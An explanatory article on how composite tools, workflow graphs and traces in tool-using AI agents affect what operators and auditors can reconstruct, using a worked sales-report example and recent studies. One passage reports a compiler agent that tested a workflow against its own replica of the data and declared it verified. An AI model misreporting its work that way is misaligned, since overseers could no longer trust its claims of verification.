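# Hidden and visible steps in tool-using AI systems: composite tools, workflow graphs and auditability

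## Tools, workflow graphs and the records they leave

A large language model is a program that produces text. On its own it cannot look up an order, delete a file or send an email. To do these things it needs tools, which are functions that the model calls by name with structured arguments and that another program runs. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly, receiving each result before it makes the next call.

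Developers can give an agent the same capability through a composite tool or a workflow graph. A composite tool, which some papers call a "meta-tool", runs two or more separable steps behind a single call. A workflow graph lists the steps and shows which output feeds which input, so that software or a person can check the arrangement before anything runs. Both can produce the same number or file, but they leave different records. Someone who asks a month later why a total is lower than expected, or whether customer data left the company, may have little else to go on.

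### The tool-call loop

In a constructed example, a company gives its office assistant, which runs on a language model, a tool named `report_sales`. The developer defines the tool with a name, a short description ("Returns total sales in US dollars for one region and one quarter") and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable specification of the arguments the tool accepts, which here are `region` and `quarter`.

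The host application, the program that runs the model, sends the model the user's question and the definitions of the available tools. These definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that they take up space there and cost money as input. Suppose the user asks for European sales in the third quarter. The model writes a structured request with the name `report_sales` and the region and quarter as arguments. The host application, not the model, executes the function, adds the return value to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then either writes an answer or requests another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that continues as long as the model's reply carries the stop reason "tool_use" and ends on any other stop reason, such as a finished answer or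 a length limit.

The function's code is never part of this exchange. Anthropic tells developers that its model Claude receives only the schema they provided and the result they returned. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for definitions, in which developers consider whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information given to the model. A definition can pass this test without describing the steps inside the function. For example, an intern could use `report_sales` correctly without knowing how it calculates the total.

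### The Model Context Protocol

In the simplest case, the company writes both the host application and the tool, but often someone else writes the tool and runs it on their own machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets host applications discover and call tools offered by separate programs called servers. The host runs one client for each server. The client sends a `tools/list` request to get the tool definitions. When the model generates a tool call, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result.

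The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out what these messages contain. A tool definition has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have an output schema that specifies the form of the result. The result holds content such as text or images, optionally structured data, and a flag for errors. It has no field reserved for a list of the steps the server carried out, though the server's developer can choose to include one in the content.

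Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the user's privacy, for example by keeping a weather service from reading unrelated messages. But by default, no single party can see the whole process. The host can see the conversation and the outer calls, while each server can see what happens inside its own tools.

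The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions at the protocol level. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument. As a side effect, anyone who reads the log later can see from the arguments that the two calls are connected. The project aims to release its next version on 30 March 2027.

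### Six steps behind one call

`report_sales` looks like a lookup. Inside, it performs six steps, which are its inner steps:

- `fetch_orders` needs the region and the quarter. It returns 1,000 orders of €100 each.
- `drop_incomplete` removes the 80 orders that lack a shipping date.
- `fetch_rate` needs only the quarter. It returns an exchange rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro.
- `convert_and_sum` needs the cleaned orders and the rate. It computes 920 × €100 × 1.10 = $101,200.
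- `write_rate_note` needs only the rate and writes a short note stating it.
- `publish` uploads the total and the note to a shared folder.

With all 1,000 orders, the total would be $110,000. `drop_incomplete` accounts for all of the missing $8,800, which is 8 percent of sales. The upload is a side effect, which is a change or data transfer that a tool causes beyond the value it returns.

If the host application keeps an ordinary log, the whole run occupies one line:

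```
2026-10-05 09:14:02  report_sales  region=Europe quarter=2026-Q3  result=101200  status=ok
```

Written as a workflow graph, the same work has six nodes, one for each step, and six edges. What travels along each edge stands in brackets:

```
fetch_orders     ->  drop_incomplete   (orders)
drop_incomplete  ->  convert_and_sum   (cleaned orders)
fetch_rate       ->  convert_and_sum   (rate)
fetch_rate       ->  write_rate_note   (rate)
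convert_and_sum  ->  publish           (total)
write_rate_note  ->  publish           (note)
```

Scientific computing has used such graphs for decades. *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems* (Suter, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) defines a workflow by its tasks, their order, the data and control dependencies between them and the rules for running them. It adds that modern workflows may also contain loops, branches and points where a person steps in. It counts even a script or a program as a workflow to some extent, so `report_sales` has a workflow however the developer builds it. The developer's choice determines whether the workflow's structure is set out in a readable document or is only implicit in the order of the function calls in the code.

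A workflow graph is useful before a run as well as after it. The biomedical platform in *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (2026) displays each analysis as a graph, with tools as nodes and data flow as edges, which a researcher can inspect before running it. Software can also check the graph, for example by confirming that no step waits for its own output. Composite tools have advantages too, and OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that always run in sequence.

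Developers choose how finely to break down the work. `fetch_orders` may itself run a dozen database operations, which a six-node graph hides just as the single call hides the six steps. Suter and colleagues distinguish workflows made of function calls, standalone programs and whole sub-workflows, and a developer can show or hide the steps at any of these levels.

### Traces and provenance

A workflow graph describes what should happen, while engineers keep a trace to record what happened in a particular run. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation for an open-source monitoring framework, describes a trace as following one request through an application. The trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation. A span has a start and an end time, an identifier, the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the outermost (root) span, the identifier of its parent. Child spans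 represent sub-operations. Developers can attach attributes, which are named values such as a customer number or a row count.

A full trace of the example would have seven spans: a root span for `report_sales` and six children. Even this trace can leave the $8,800 unexplained. By OpenTelemetry's convention, a span keeps the status "Unset" when its operation finishes without an error. All seven spans would have that status, because `drop_incomplete` worked as written and nothing else failed. The 80 dropped orders would be visible only if someone had attached row counts to the `drop_incomplete` span, showing 1,000 rows going in and 920 coming out.

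The trace's parent links also don't show where each step's data came from. The trace has six parent links and the workflow graph has six edges, but they are different links. A parent link records only that one operation happened inside another. Every inner step has `report_sales` as its parent, and a span can have only one parent, whereas `convert_and_sum` takes input from two steps. Timestamps do not supply the missing information. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing in AI agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do not treat succession in time as a relation between steps, because a step can follow another without depending on it. OpenTelemetry lets developers add other links between spans to mark causal ties, but these are optional.

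A trace also breaks at any program that does not pass along the trace's identifier, which is needed to join spans from different programs. *WasmLens* (2026) deals with applications assembled from WebAssembly components, which are precompiled modules that connect through declared interfaces. Developers often assemble them without access to the source code. A component without tracing code becomes a "dark node", where the trace breaks. A tool on a remote MCP server can also be a dark node, in which case the host's trace shows only the call and the result.

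Provenance is the record of which data, steps and responsible parties a result came from. Its standard vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) organises this vocabulary around three classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a table of orders. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is broader than "AI agent". In the example, the orders, the rate, the note and the total are entities, the six steps are activities, and the agents include the employee who asked, the assistant and the company that runs the server.

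Relations connect the classes. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. Moreau and Missier explain that derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but that such a chain is not sufficient. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the same activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the wrapped call's record has one activity that used a region and a quarter and generated a total and a note, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the note depends on the region.

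PROV can also describe the workflow graph as a plan, an entity that represents the steps someone intended. An auditor can compare the recorded run against that plan.

### Opaque to whom

Composition is opaque to an observer who sees only the outer call and its result, and transparent to one who sees each step with its inputs, outputs and place in the order. Calling a composition opaque or transparent therefore requires naming the observer. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists five audiences for transparency: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. For tool calls, four observers cover most cases: the model, the operator of the host application, the end user and the outside auditor. A regulator is in much the same position as an auditor, since both work from records that other people kept. The model is not on the paper's list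 but belongs here because it chooses the next call based on the information available to it.

Suppose another company runs `report_sales` on a remote server. The model has the description, the arguments and the figure 101200. The operator has those plus the log line, and could learn more only by asking the server's owner. If the operator had written the tool, they could read its source code, but the model would have the same information as before.

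The end user's view depends on the interface. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call and let a person refuse it. For this tool the inputs are "Europe" and "2026-Q3", which don't mention an upload. The user can also ask the assistant how it arrived at the total, but in this case the assistant would be guessing. Wang and colleagues class an agent's own account as a *declared* record, the weakest kind, below links that the software emitted while running and links that an analyst inferred later.

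Real systems differ in who can see each step. In *DADL* (2026), a language for describing tool libraries to AI agents, composite tools are short scripts that run on the server and call simpler tools. The server logs every inner call along with the composite's name, so the composition is hidden from the model but fairly clear to anyone who reads the logs. With Anthropic's own web search tool, by contrast, one request may trigger several searches on Anthropic's servers, and the model reads each result as it arrives, while the customer's application takes no part. The response then lists the searches and their results, so the operator normally learns of the steps, but too late to stop one.

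An outside auditor is usually the last to examine the records and has the least information. Wang and colleagues point out that the reader and producer of a trace are often different parties, and an auditor depends on what the producer chose to record, kept, and was willing to hand over.

### Auditability cost

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms that people tend to confuse. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make auditing possible.

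The auditability lost by wrapping steps in one call is whatever a given observer can no longer establish, or can establish only with extra effort. Assessing this loss requires comparing two records of the same work against a list of questions. In the table, a dash means that the reader cannot tell, and the last column assumes that each step's record includes its inputs, outputs and status.

| Question | One-line log | Graph alone | Graph plus a record of each step |
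|---|---|---|---|
| What total came back? | $101,200 | – | $101,200 |
| Does any step remove orders? | – | Yes, `drop_incomplete` | Yes, `drop_incomplete` |
| How many orders did it remove? | – | – | 80 of 1,000 |
| Which exchange rate applied? | – | – | 1.10 |
| Does the note depend on the region? | – | No | No |
| Did data go to a shared folder? | – | `publish` should send it there | Yes |
| If the call fails, at which step? | – | – | The step with the error |
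| Was it right to drop the 80 orders? | – | – | – |

The graph alone is of limited use because it shows the structure but none of the values. The bottom row does not count as lost information, because the answer depends on the company's rules for counting a sale and no record of the run can settle it.

With extra work, an operator who has access to the source code can recover some of the information marked by dashes in the log's column. The operator can see that the code excludes incomplete orders, then rerun the query and count them. This works as long as the data have not changed. Shipping dates tend to arrive late. If clerks have filled in all 80 missing dates by November, the same call returns $110,000, and nothing visible explains the October figure.

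Two measures from Nian and colleagues describe the loss more exactly. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. The one-line log has zero coverage of the six inner steps. A log that listed the six step names without values would have full coverage, but its reader still would not know about the 80 orders.

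Missing fields also limit which rules an auditor can enforce. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check against a record, with three possible verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that if a rule requires some field and none of the relevant entries contains it, the verdict is undecidable no matter how many events the log holds. Suppose the company forbids uploads to shared folders without prior approval. To apply the rule to `report_sales`, an auditor needs to know that an upload took place, when it did, and whether an approval came before it. The one-line log has no field for any of these, so the verdict would be undecidable even with a year of such lines.

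## Fixed sequences of steps packed into one tool

A developer may pack six steps into `report_sales` without meaning to hide any of them. Packing saves money and time, and it moves decisions from a language model, which may get them wrong, into code that makes them the same way on every run. Whether these benefits justify having only one line in the log depends on how large the savings are and whether achieving them requires hiding the steps.

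### What packing saves

If the company offered the six steps as separate tools and the model requested them one at a time, the host application would have to call the model seven times, once for each request and once for the final answer. With the composite tool, it calls the model twice. The difference in tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill text, can be much larger. If one order takes 30 tokens, the 1,000 orders from `fetch_orders` take 30,000. The host resends the whole conversation with every call, so the model reads 180,000 tokens of orders over the six remaining calls. It also has to copy all 1,000 orders into the arguments of `drop_incomplete`. A careful developer would return an identifier instead of the orders, and providers discount repeated input, but the host would still make five more model calls than with the composite tool.

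In *How to Chain Tools in OpenAI Function Calls?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer has one tool that creates data and another that uploads it to the cloud, and considers the model call between them redundant. OpenAI advises combining functions in such cases. If `mark_location()` always follows `query_location()`, for example, the developer should move the marking into the query function. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating events with a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. Combining steps this way keeps intermediate results from filling the model's limited context and gives the model fewer opportunities to pick the wrong tool or argument.

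Code can also enforce a business rule that a model might skip. In OpenAI's refund example, the application already knows which order the customer selected, so the tool `submit_refund()` takes no order number and the code supplies it. The model therefore cannot refund the wrong order. Similarly, the code of `report_sales` guarantees that every total uses the right quarter's exchange rate and leaves out incomplete orders, even when a question calls for including them.

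It is less clear how often a model would go wrong without such help. Sam Partee, head of engineering at the tool company Arcade.dev, argues that agents handle long chains of calls badly. *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of his 2026 talk, reports that six or more sequential calls fail more than half the time in multiple benchmarks, but does not name the benchmarks. That failure rate is plausible, since an agent that gets each call right 89% of the time, with independent errors, completes six in a row about half the time.

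But the figure depends heavily on the model and the task. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, ran an agent on three kinds of request from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent solved 29 of 30 tasks, with about ten model calls per task. Packing steps into one tool can add little reliability to an agent like that, so the main reason to do it is to lower the cost.

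### How Agent Workflow Optimization chooses the steps

Developers usually decide by hand which steps to combine into one tool. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Workflow Optimization, a method developed at the Swiss university EPFL that selects these steps from records of past runs. The resulting meta-tools run a fixed sequence of calls without using a model between them.

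The method first reduces traces to sequences of tool calls, leaving out the model's reasoning between the calls. It then builds a state graph from these sequences, in which each node represents all the calls the agent has made so far and each edge represents the next call. At this stage the runs hardly overlap, because two runs that differ only in a user number occupy different nodes.

Experts then write rules that merge equivalent nodes. For AppWorld, the rules let read operations occur in any order, let actions in unrelated apps such as Gmail and Spotify swap places, replaced user numbers with a placeholder, and folded repeated actions, such as paging through search results, into a loop. This shrank the graph from 2,428 nodes to 249. Writing the rules requires judgement, because someone has to know which calls have side effects that make their order important. An AI agent also wrote rules,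 which cut a graph of 5,432 nodes to 1,163 in 100 rounds. But the agent's rules could number in the thousands, and the authors found it hard to tell whether a few bad ones had spoiled the result.

After merging, each edge gets a weight *w*, the number of runs that followed it. The algorithm considers only edges whose weight reaches a threshold T. It picks the heaviest one, preferring the edge nearest the start in a tie, and tries to extend it into a chain. From the last node *y* in the chain, it moves on to a child node *z* only if more than half of the outgoing weight leads there:

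```
w(y -> z)  >  1/2 × (total weight of all edges leaving y)
```

In a constructed example, an office assistant has 100 recorded runs and T is 20. The merged graph contains these edges:

```
start            ->  search_employee   80
start            ->  various others    20
search_employee  ->  get_document      60
search_employee  ->  get_calendar      20
get_document     ->  get_address       25
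get_document     ->  read_review       20
get_document     ->  update_profile    15
```

The heaviest edge leads from the start to `search_employee`, so the new tool begins there. Of the 80 runs that reached this point, 60 went on to `get_document`. That is more than half, so the algorithm adds `get_document` to the chain. The largest group of those 60 runs, 25, went on to `get_address`, but this is fewer than half, so the chain stops. The resulting meta-tool looks up an employee and fetches a document in one call. The algorithm then compresses the graph, treating the new tool as a single step, and searches again until it finds no more candidates. The agent can still look up an employee's calendar with its original tools, which it keeps.

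This example shows why the cut-off is one half. The two-step tool saves one model call in each of 60 runs, or 60 calls. A three-step tool would save two calls in each of 25 runs, or 50 calls. Offering both would save 85 calls, but the model would have to choose between two similar tools. *CIPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to choose between single calls and packed procedures, criticizes direct merging because it can create many overlapping candidates.

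The weights measure only how often one call follows another. Like timestamps in a trace, they do not establish that the later call depends on the earlier one. *TraceCompiler* (2026), which turns repeated traces into mostly deterministic workflows, adds that the earlier call may have been a failed attempt. According to García-Carrasco and colleagues, the system links two calls only when one takes a value that only the other could have supplied, and it refuses to compile a task if the traces do not fully determine an irreversible side effect.

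Agent Workflow Optimization has no such test in its selection rule. If 51 of 100 runs uploaded their result to a shared folder, the rule would allow the upload into the tool's chain, and every later call would upload its result, even for users who only wanted a number. An expert would have to notice the problem before adding the tool.

### Measured savings

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks with two models from autumn 2025, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three simulated websites, a Reddit-style forum, a classified-ads site and a shop. Each site got two meta-tools, one that enters a search and one that writes and submits a comment or review. For AppWorld, they used 168 tasks across nine simulated apps and created five meta-tools, all login routines. In the table, the figures to the left of each arrow are without meta-tools and those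 to the right are with them.

| Benchmark and model | Model calls | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT 5.1 | 9,433 → 8,906 (−5.6%) | 20.9% → 21.5% | $44.50 → $42.00 |
| VisualWebArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,695 → 7,807 (−10.2%) | 25.0% → 29.2% | $272.30 → $244.50 |
| AppWorld, GPT 5.1 | 3,665 → 3,229 (−11.9%) | 69.6% → 73.2% | $31.59 → $26.85 |
| AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,801 → 2,588 (−7.6%) | 89.3% → 85.7% | $29.63 → $28.39 |

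The savings in model calls are consistent but modest. The effect on success is less clear. Claude solved about six fewer AppWorld tasks with the meta-tools. The authors checked that the tools were appropriate and attributed the drop to randomness. GPT 5.1's gain on the same benchmark was also six tasks, so randomness could explain that too.

The largest gain, 4.2 percentage points for Claude on VisualWebArena, looks more reliable because it appears on all three websites. But Claude used a meta-tool in only 16.3% of those tasks. To produce the whole gain, the meta-tools would have had to turn failure into success in about a quarter of the tasks where Claude used them.

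Fewer model calls did not always save time either. Claude's average AppWorld task took 75.6 seconds without the meta-tools and 88.1 seconds with them. GPT-OSS 120B, a weaker model with downloadable weights, solved somewhat more tasks with the meta-tools but made 4.2% more model calls on AppWorld and 19% more on the forum tasks. The authors observed that it often failed to keep track of what it had already done and called a meta-tool again. Because the AppWorld traces came from across the full benchmark, the test gives little evidence of how the tools would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

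The five login routines show what a composite tool can leave out of a log. Each one first calls `supervisor.show_account_passwords()` and then logs in to one app with the username and password. The model sees only a tool such as `spotify_auto_login()`, which takes no arguments. Someone reading a log of outer calls would learn that the agent logged in to Spotify, but not that the tool had retrieved stored passwords to do it. Hiding this step can also protect the passwords. If the tool returns only the logged-in session, they never enter the conversation, where the model could repeat them or a log could store them.

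With GPT 5.1, model calls per AppWorld task fell from 21.8 to 19.2, but database operations hardly changed, going from 26.2 to 25.7. Fewer of the agent's decisions were visible to the host application, though the agent did nearly the same things to the data, so there was almost as much work to account for. Abuzakuk and colleagues measured calls, tokens, cost, running time, run length and success. They did not test auditability, such as whether someone with only the outer calls could find a fault, identify a side effect or reconstruct a run. Nor did they examine what happens when a service behind a meta-tool changes after the developer has built the tool.

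### Limits on the size of a composite tool

Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSM*, build composite tools for an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. Their selection rule is simpler. A sequence of tools qualifies if the share of recorded runs that contain it reaches a threshold τ:

```
(runs containing the sequence) / (all runs)  >=  τ
```

With τ at 0.25, this rule would accept `search_employee`, `get_document` and `get_address` as one tool for the office assistant, because 25 of the 100 runs contain all three in order. Agent Workflow Optimization left `get_address` out. However, AgentSM combines tools only within one phase of the work, such as exploring the database or validating an answer, and it leaves out any tool that several phases use. It also caps the number of steps in a composite tool to keep all the tools from merging into one. A language model then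 writes each composite tool's name and summary, so the agent's knowledge of the steps depends on how well that summary matches the code.

One of the resulting tools, `local_exploration`, reads an external knowledge file and the database's structure together, because the agent nearly always needs both at the start. Both steps only read data, so few others would be safer to pack together.

The reported benefit is large. On a sample of 75 questions from the Spider 2.0 Lite benchmark, the full system answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 16.2% for a version without composite tools. Without them, the average number of steps rose from 16.0 to 20.8 and the average time from 252 to 524 seconds. The authors attribute part of the accuracy gain to the limit on steps, since an agent that explores in fewer steps is more likely to reach an answer before the limit. A higher limit might therefore shrink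 the difference. Oddly, the version without composite tools also did worse than a plain coding agent, which had neither these tools nor stored traces and scored 24.7% on the full benchmark. A system designed around composite tools may perform worse without them than a system that never had them, so the 36-point difference probably overstates what they would add elsewhere.

A cap on tool size has some independent support. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same functions packaged in four ways: as eight to ten small tools, four task-level tools, two tools (one for reading and one for making changes) or a single tool. They tested nine small models on 81 scenarios, such as setting a house to night mode, for a total of 8,748 runs. The agents completed 49% of tasks with four tools, 42% with eight to ten and 36% with one. In 28.2% of the single-tool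 runs, the model didn't call the tool.

The models tested were small enough to run on local hardware, and larger ones may perform better. The experiment also differs from packing a fixed sequence into one tool, because the single tool, `smart_home`, takes an argument such as `set_mode` that names the operation, and the agent may still have to call it five times. A log of those calls would show each operation. The results support a moderate reduction in the number of tools, which can be done without hiding any steps.

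A system can also switch from a packed skill to its individual steps during a run. *Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a design that does this when the packed skill fails, which gives the agent some chance of working around the step that broke.

### Savings with the steps in view

Most of an agent's cost comes from repeated model calls, so removing some of those calls should save money, whether or not it hides the steps. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this with whole tasks instead of short sequences. They gave successful traces to a compiler agent, which wrote a workflow graph for each kind of request. Some nodes run ordinary code, while others use a model to choose from a declared set of options or write free text. An engine then follows the graph and calls a model only at the nodes that use one.

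The request to remove songs released before a certain year, for example, became a graph of 13 steps with no model call. The request to move a wake-up alarm needed a model to make two small decisions about which type of alarm the user meant and which direction to move it.

The graphs solved all 30 tasks that the compiler had not seen, while the agent that had produced the traces solved 29. The median run cost $0.000023 instead of $0.002276, about 98 times less, and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Compiling a graph took three to five minutes and recovered its cost after 31 to 50 runs. These savings are far larger than those of Agent Workflow Optimization, but the two methods do different jobs. The compiled graphs can handle new users and new data, but only in requests whose wording had already appeared in the traces, whereas an agent with meta-tools can still attempt any request.

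A person can read these graphs before they run, which is what matters when choosing between a graph and a composite tool. By design, code nodes cannot call a model, because that would hide the call and its cost inside opaque code. A developer can therefore reduce model calls for a recurring task and still have the list of steps, so cost is a weak reason to hide the steps, although it is a good reason to fix their sequence.

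### Validate once, then trust the call

A better defence of wrapping steps in one tool is that it makes auditing easier rather than harder. Reviewers who have to read every step of every run will soon stop reading carefully, but once they have thoroughly checked the tool, they can read a call to it at a glance.

Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) make this case for particle physics in *HEPTAPOD*. HEPTAPOD is a framework in which a language model coordinates established physics programs. A typical task is to simulate collisions that produce a hypothetical particle called a leptoquark, then check that its mass can be recovered from the particles it decays into. The task runs through several programs in sequence, each with its own configuration files and data formats. An agent could write new code to connect them every time or call tools that the developers have already written and tested.

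The authors turn an operation into a tool if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- It recurs across many analyses.
- Its inputs and outputs have a stable format, so that other tools can rely on them.
- A reviewer can verify its correctness from the call signature, meaning the tool's name and arguments, without reading code on every run.
- It wraps external software whose configuration and errors are better handled in one place.
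- Its results must be identical across runs and studies, which calls for a fixed, versioned implementation.

They leave everything else, such as an unusual plot, to code that the model writes when needed. That code carries what they call "verification debt", because someone must check freshly generated code each time it runs, while a tool needs validating only once. Wrapping the steps in a tool therefore makes a study with 50 runs easier to audit, since a reviewer can validate the tool and read 50 short calls instead of 50 scripts that may differ in small ways.

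Menzo and colleagues also tested the effect on reliability. They ran the leptoquark task ten times with the physics tools and ten times with only general functions for files, shell commands and Python, plus working instructions for launching the programs. All runs used GPT-OSS-120B. A run succeeded if the reconstructed masses peaked at the three values used in the simulation. Seven of the ten runs with the physics tools succeeded, and none of the ten without them did.

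Part of the gap arose because this model had trouble passing whole scripts as correctly formatted arguments. Nine of the ten runs without physics tools hit at least one such formatting failure. The authors accept that stronger models may gain less from the tools, but argue that they would still be worth having for reproducibility and review. In the three failures with the physics tools, the simulation ran to the end but the final reconstruction did not pass, so validating each tool does not validate the way an agent combines them.

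HEPTAPOD makes the strongest case for wrapping, but it also keeps the main stages of its own analysis visible. It provides separate tools for preparing the model, generating collisions, simulating the debris, grouping it into jets and reconstructing masses, although its argument might seem to permit packing the whole analysis into one call. The configuration files remain readable, and the framework saves every call with its arguments and outputs.

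### The 80 orders under this test

`report_sales` would meet most of HEPTAPOD's criteria. It recurs every quarter, takes two simple arguments and should give everyone the same answer. Even if its developer had tested it carefully in July and the company had trusted it since, the call on 5 October would still have returned $101,200 when all the orders totalled $110,000.

One possible explanation is that the tool changed. Its developer could have added `drop_incomplete` in September without changing the name, description or input schema. The July validation would then apply to code that no longer runs, and the log line would not show the change. A validated tool can be trusted only if the log records, with each call, a version number that changes whenever the code does.

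The tool might also have worked exactly as it did in July, using a procedure that the reader of the call did not know about. A reviewer can judge a call from its signature only if the signature or its attached documentation shows the choices that affect the result. In the HEPTAPOD example, the call that reconstructs masses includes the minimum separation between particles (0.4) and the method of pairing them, so a physicist who disagrees with the 0.4 can object after reading the call. An accountant who reads the arguments "Europe" and "2026-Q3" can't object to the rule about shipping dates, because it is neither an argument nor part of the description.

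Even if the tool's version is fixed and its rule is disclosed, the inputs may fall outside the range that the developer tested. For example, the July test might have used a quarter that had closed months earlier, with only 5 of its 1,000 orders still lacking a shipping date. Dropping them would have lowered the total by 5 × €100 × 1.10 = $550, or 0.5%, which the developer could reasonably have considered harmless. On 5 October, five days after the third quarter ended, 80 dates were missing, and the same code lowered the total by 8%. The input schema accepts both calls because each has a valid region and a valid quarter. Neither the schema nor the call signature shows how many dates are missing from the database.

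The validation must also be sound. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe an early attempt in which their compiler agent built its own replica of the music artists from the traces and tested the workflow on that instead of the live system. The agent then declared the workflow verified, although the test showed only that the workflow matched the agent's own replica. A developer who tests `report_sales` on a sample in which every order has a shipping date would make a similar mistake, because `drop_incomplete` would never remove anything.

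All of this is repairable without unpacking the tool. In HEPTAPOD's worked example, the reconstruction tool returns the number of events it analysed, 10,000, and the number it reconstructed successfully, 9,830. The 170 missing events are visible to the model, to the operator and to anyone who reads the saved output. `report_sales` could do the same and state its version and its rule for incomplete orders:

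```
2026-10-05 09:14:02  report_sales  version=2.3  region=Europe quarter=2026-Q3
                     incomplete=exclude  found=1000 used=920  result=101200  status=ok
```

This is still one tool call with two model calls around it, and the extra fields add a few tokens. A summary like this covers only the inner steps that its author expected someone to ask about. An employee who asks why the total is low would have the answer within seconds, but an auditor who asks about the upload to the shared folder would not, because the developer chose the fields with only orders in mind.

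## Agents and scripts that run inside a tool call

`report_sales` runs the same six steps every time, so an operator with the source code can work out roughly what happened on 5 October. This no longer works if the tool contains a language model or runs a script that a model just wrote, because the model chooses the steps during the run and may choose different ones the next day. The operator then needs a record of the run, since the source code shows only what the tool could have done.

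### An agent offered as a tool

A developer can expose an agent as a tool. The outer agent sends a request, the inner agent runs its own loop of model and tool calls, and the outer agent receives the final answer as the tool's result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a handoff, in which a specialist agent takes over the conversation. OpenAI recommends agents as tools when a manager agent should stay responsible for the reply and the specialist has a bounded task, such as summarizing a text.

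If the company replaced the code in `report_sales` with an inner agent that can query the order database, that agent might leave out incomplete orders on one run and include them on the next. The outer agent would receive $101,200 or $110,000, with no explanation unless the inner agent gave one.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets one agent call another as a tool through a function named `as_tool`. In *Getting Agent events with agents-as-tools*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described an application that printed status updates from the event stream, the live feed of what the agents are doing. Agent A could call agent B as a tool, and B could call agent C. When B handled a task itself, the stream showed its calls to C. When A handled the task and called B, the stream showed the call to B but not B's calls to C. Running without streaming seemed to make no difference.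 The developer eventually wrote their own code on top of a lower-level interface to see more of what the agents were doing.

The problem was on the SDK's public issue list by July 2025, when a contributor, vrtnis (2025), proposed an option to copy the inner agent's tool calls and outputs into the outer stream. In December the maintainer seratch (2025) called streaming for agents as tools one of the most common feature requests and added a handler option to the JavaScript version. Developers can now attach a handler when they turn an agent into a tool, and the handler receives that agent's events. seratch preferred this because a single stream with several agents' events could be confusing. The Python version has an equivalent, `on_stream`. A developer who attaches no handler still gets no live view of the inner steps.

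The SDK's trace is separate from the event stream. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, it normally records each model call, tool calls with their outputs, handoffs, guardrails (automatic checks on inputs and outputs) and any spans the developer adds. Tracing is on by default in ordinary server-side use. The SDK nests each new span under the current one, so an inner agent's calls should appear beneath the tool call that started it. The developer in the forum thread may have had the missing calls in the tracing dashboard, although that would not have helped a user watching the status updates. Developers can stop the trace from storing inputs and outputs, which may be sensitive. For the sales agent, the trace would then show that a query ran but not that it excluded 80 orders.

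An end user can see more of the inner agent's work than the outer agent can. In Cloudflare's *Agents as tools*, the outer model receives a summary from the inner agent, while the user interface can show the inner agent's timeline beside the tool call and replay it after a page refresh. Cloudflare keeps each run until the developer deletes it. The interface also needs information about which agent produced each message. AG-UI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, warns that without this information, the output of three researcher subagents working at once appears as one undivided block of text.

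### Model calls behind a tool interface

A tool can also contain just one model call. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) call this a "pseudo-tool" in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. It looks like an ordinary tool to its caller, but it solves its subtask by calling a language model with a restricted context. Its answer depends on a few named inputs, rather than on all the preceding text as in a normal agent loop, so developers can test or replace it separately.

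The framework separates a tool's interface (its name, typed inputs, output type and description) from its implementation, which can be a model call, ordinary Python code, an agent with its own tools, or code that a model writes on the spot. A developer can switch between these without changing the interface, which makes the outer log harder to interpret.

A learning method in the same paper can make the switch automatically. A strong coding model uses a pseudo-tool's past inputs and outputs to write a Python function that replaces the model call. If the function declines an input, the original model call handles it. One call to a tool can therefore run code while another runs a model, and a log of outer calls would look the same for both. If the function returns a wrong answer instead of declining, the workflow cannot recover.

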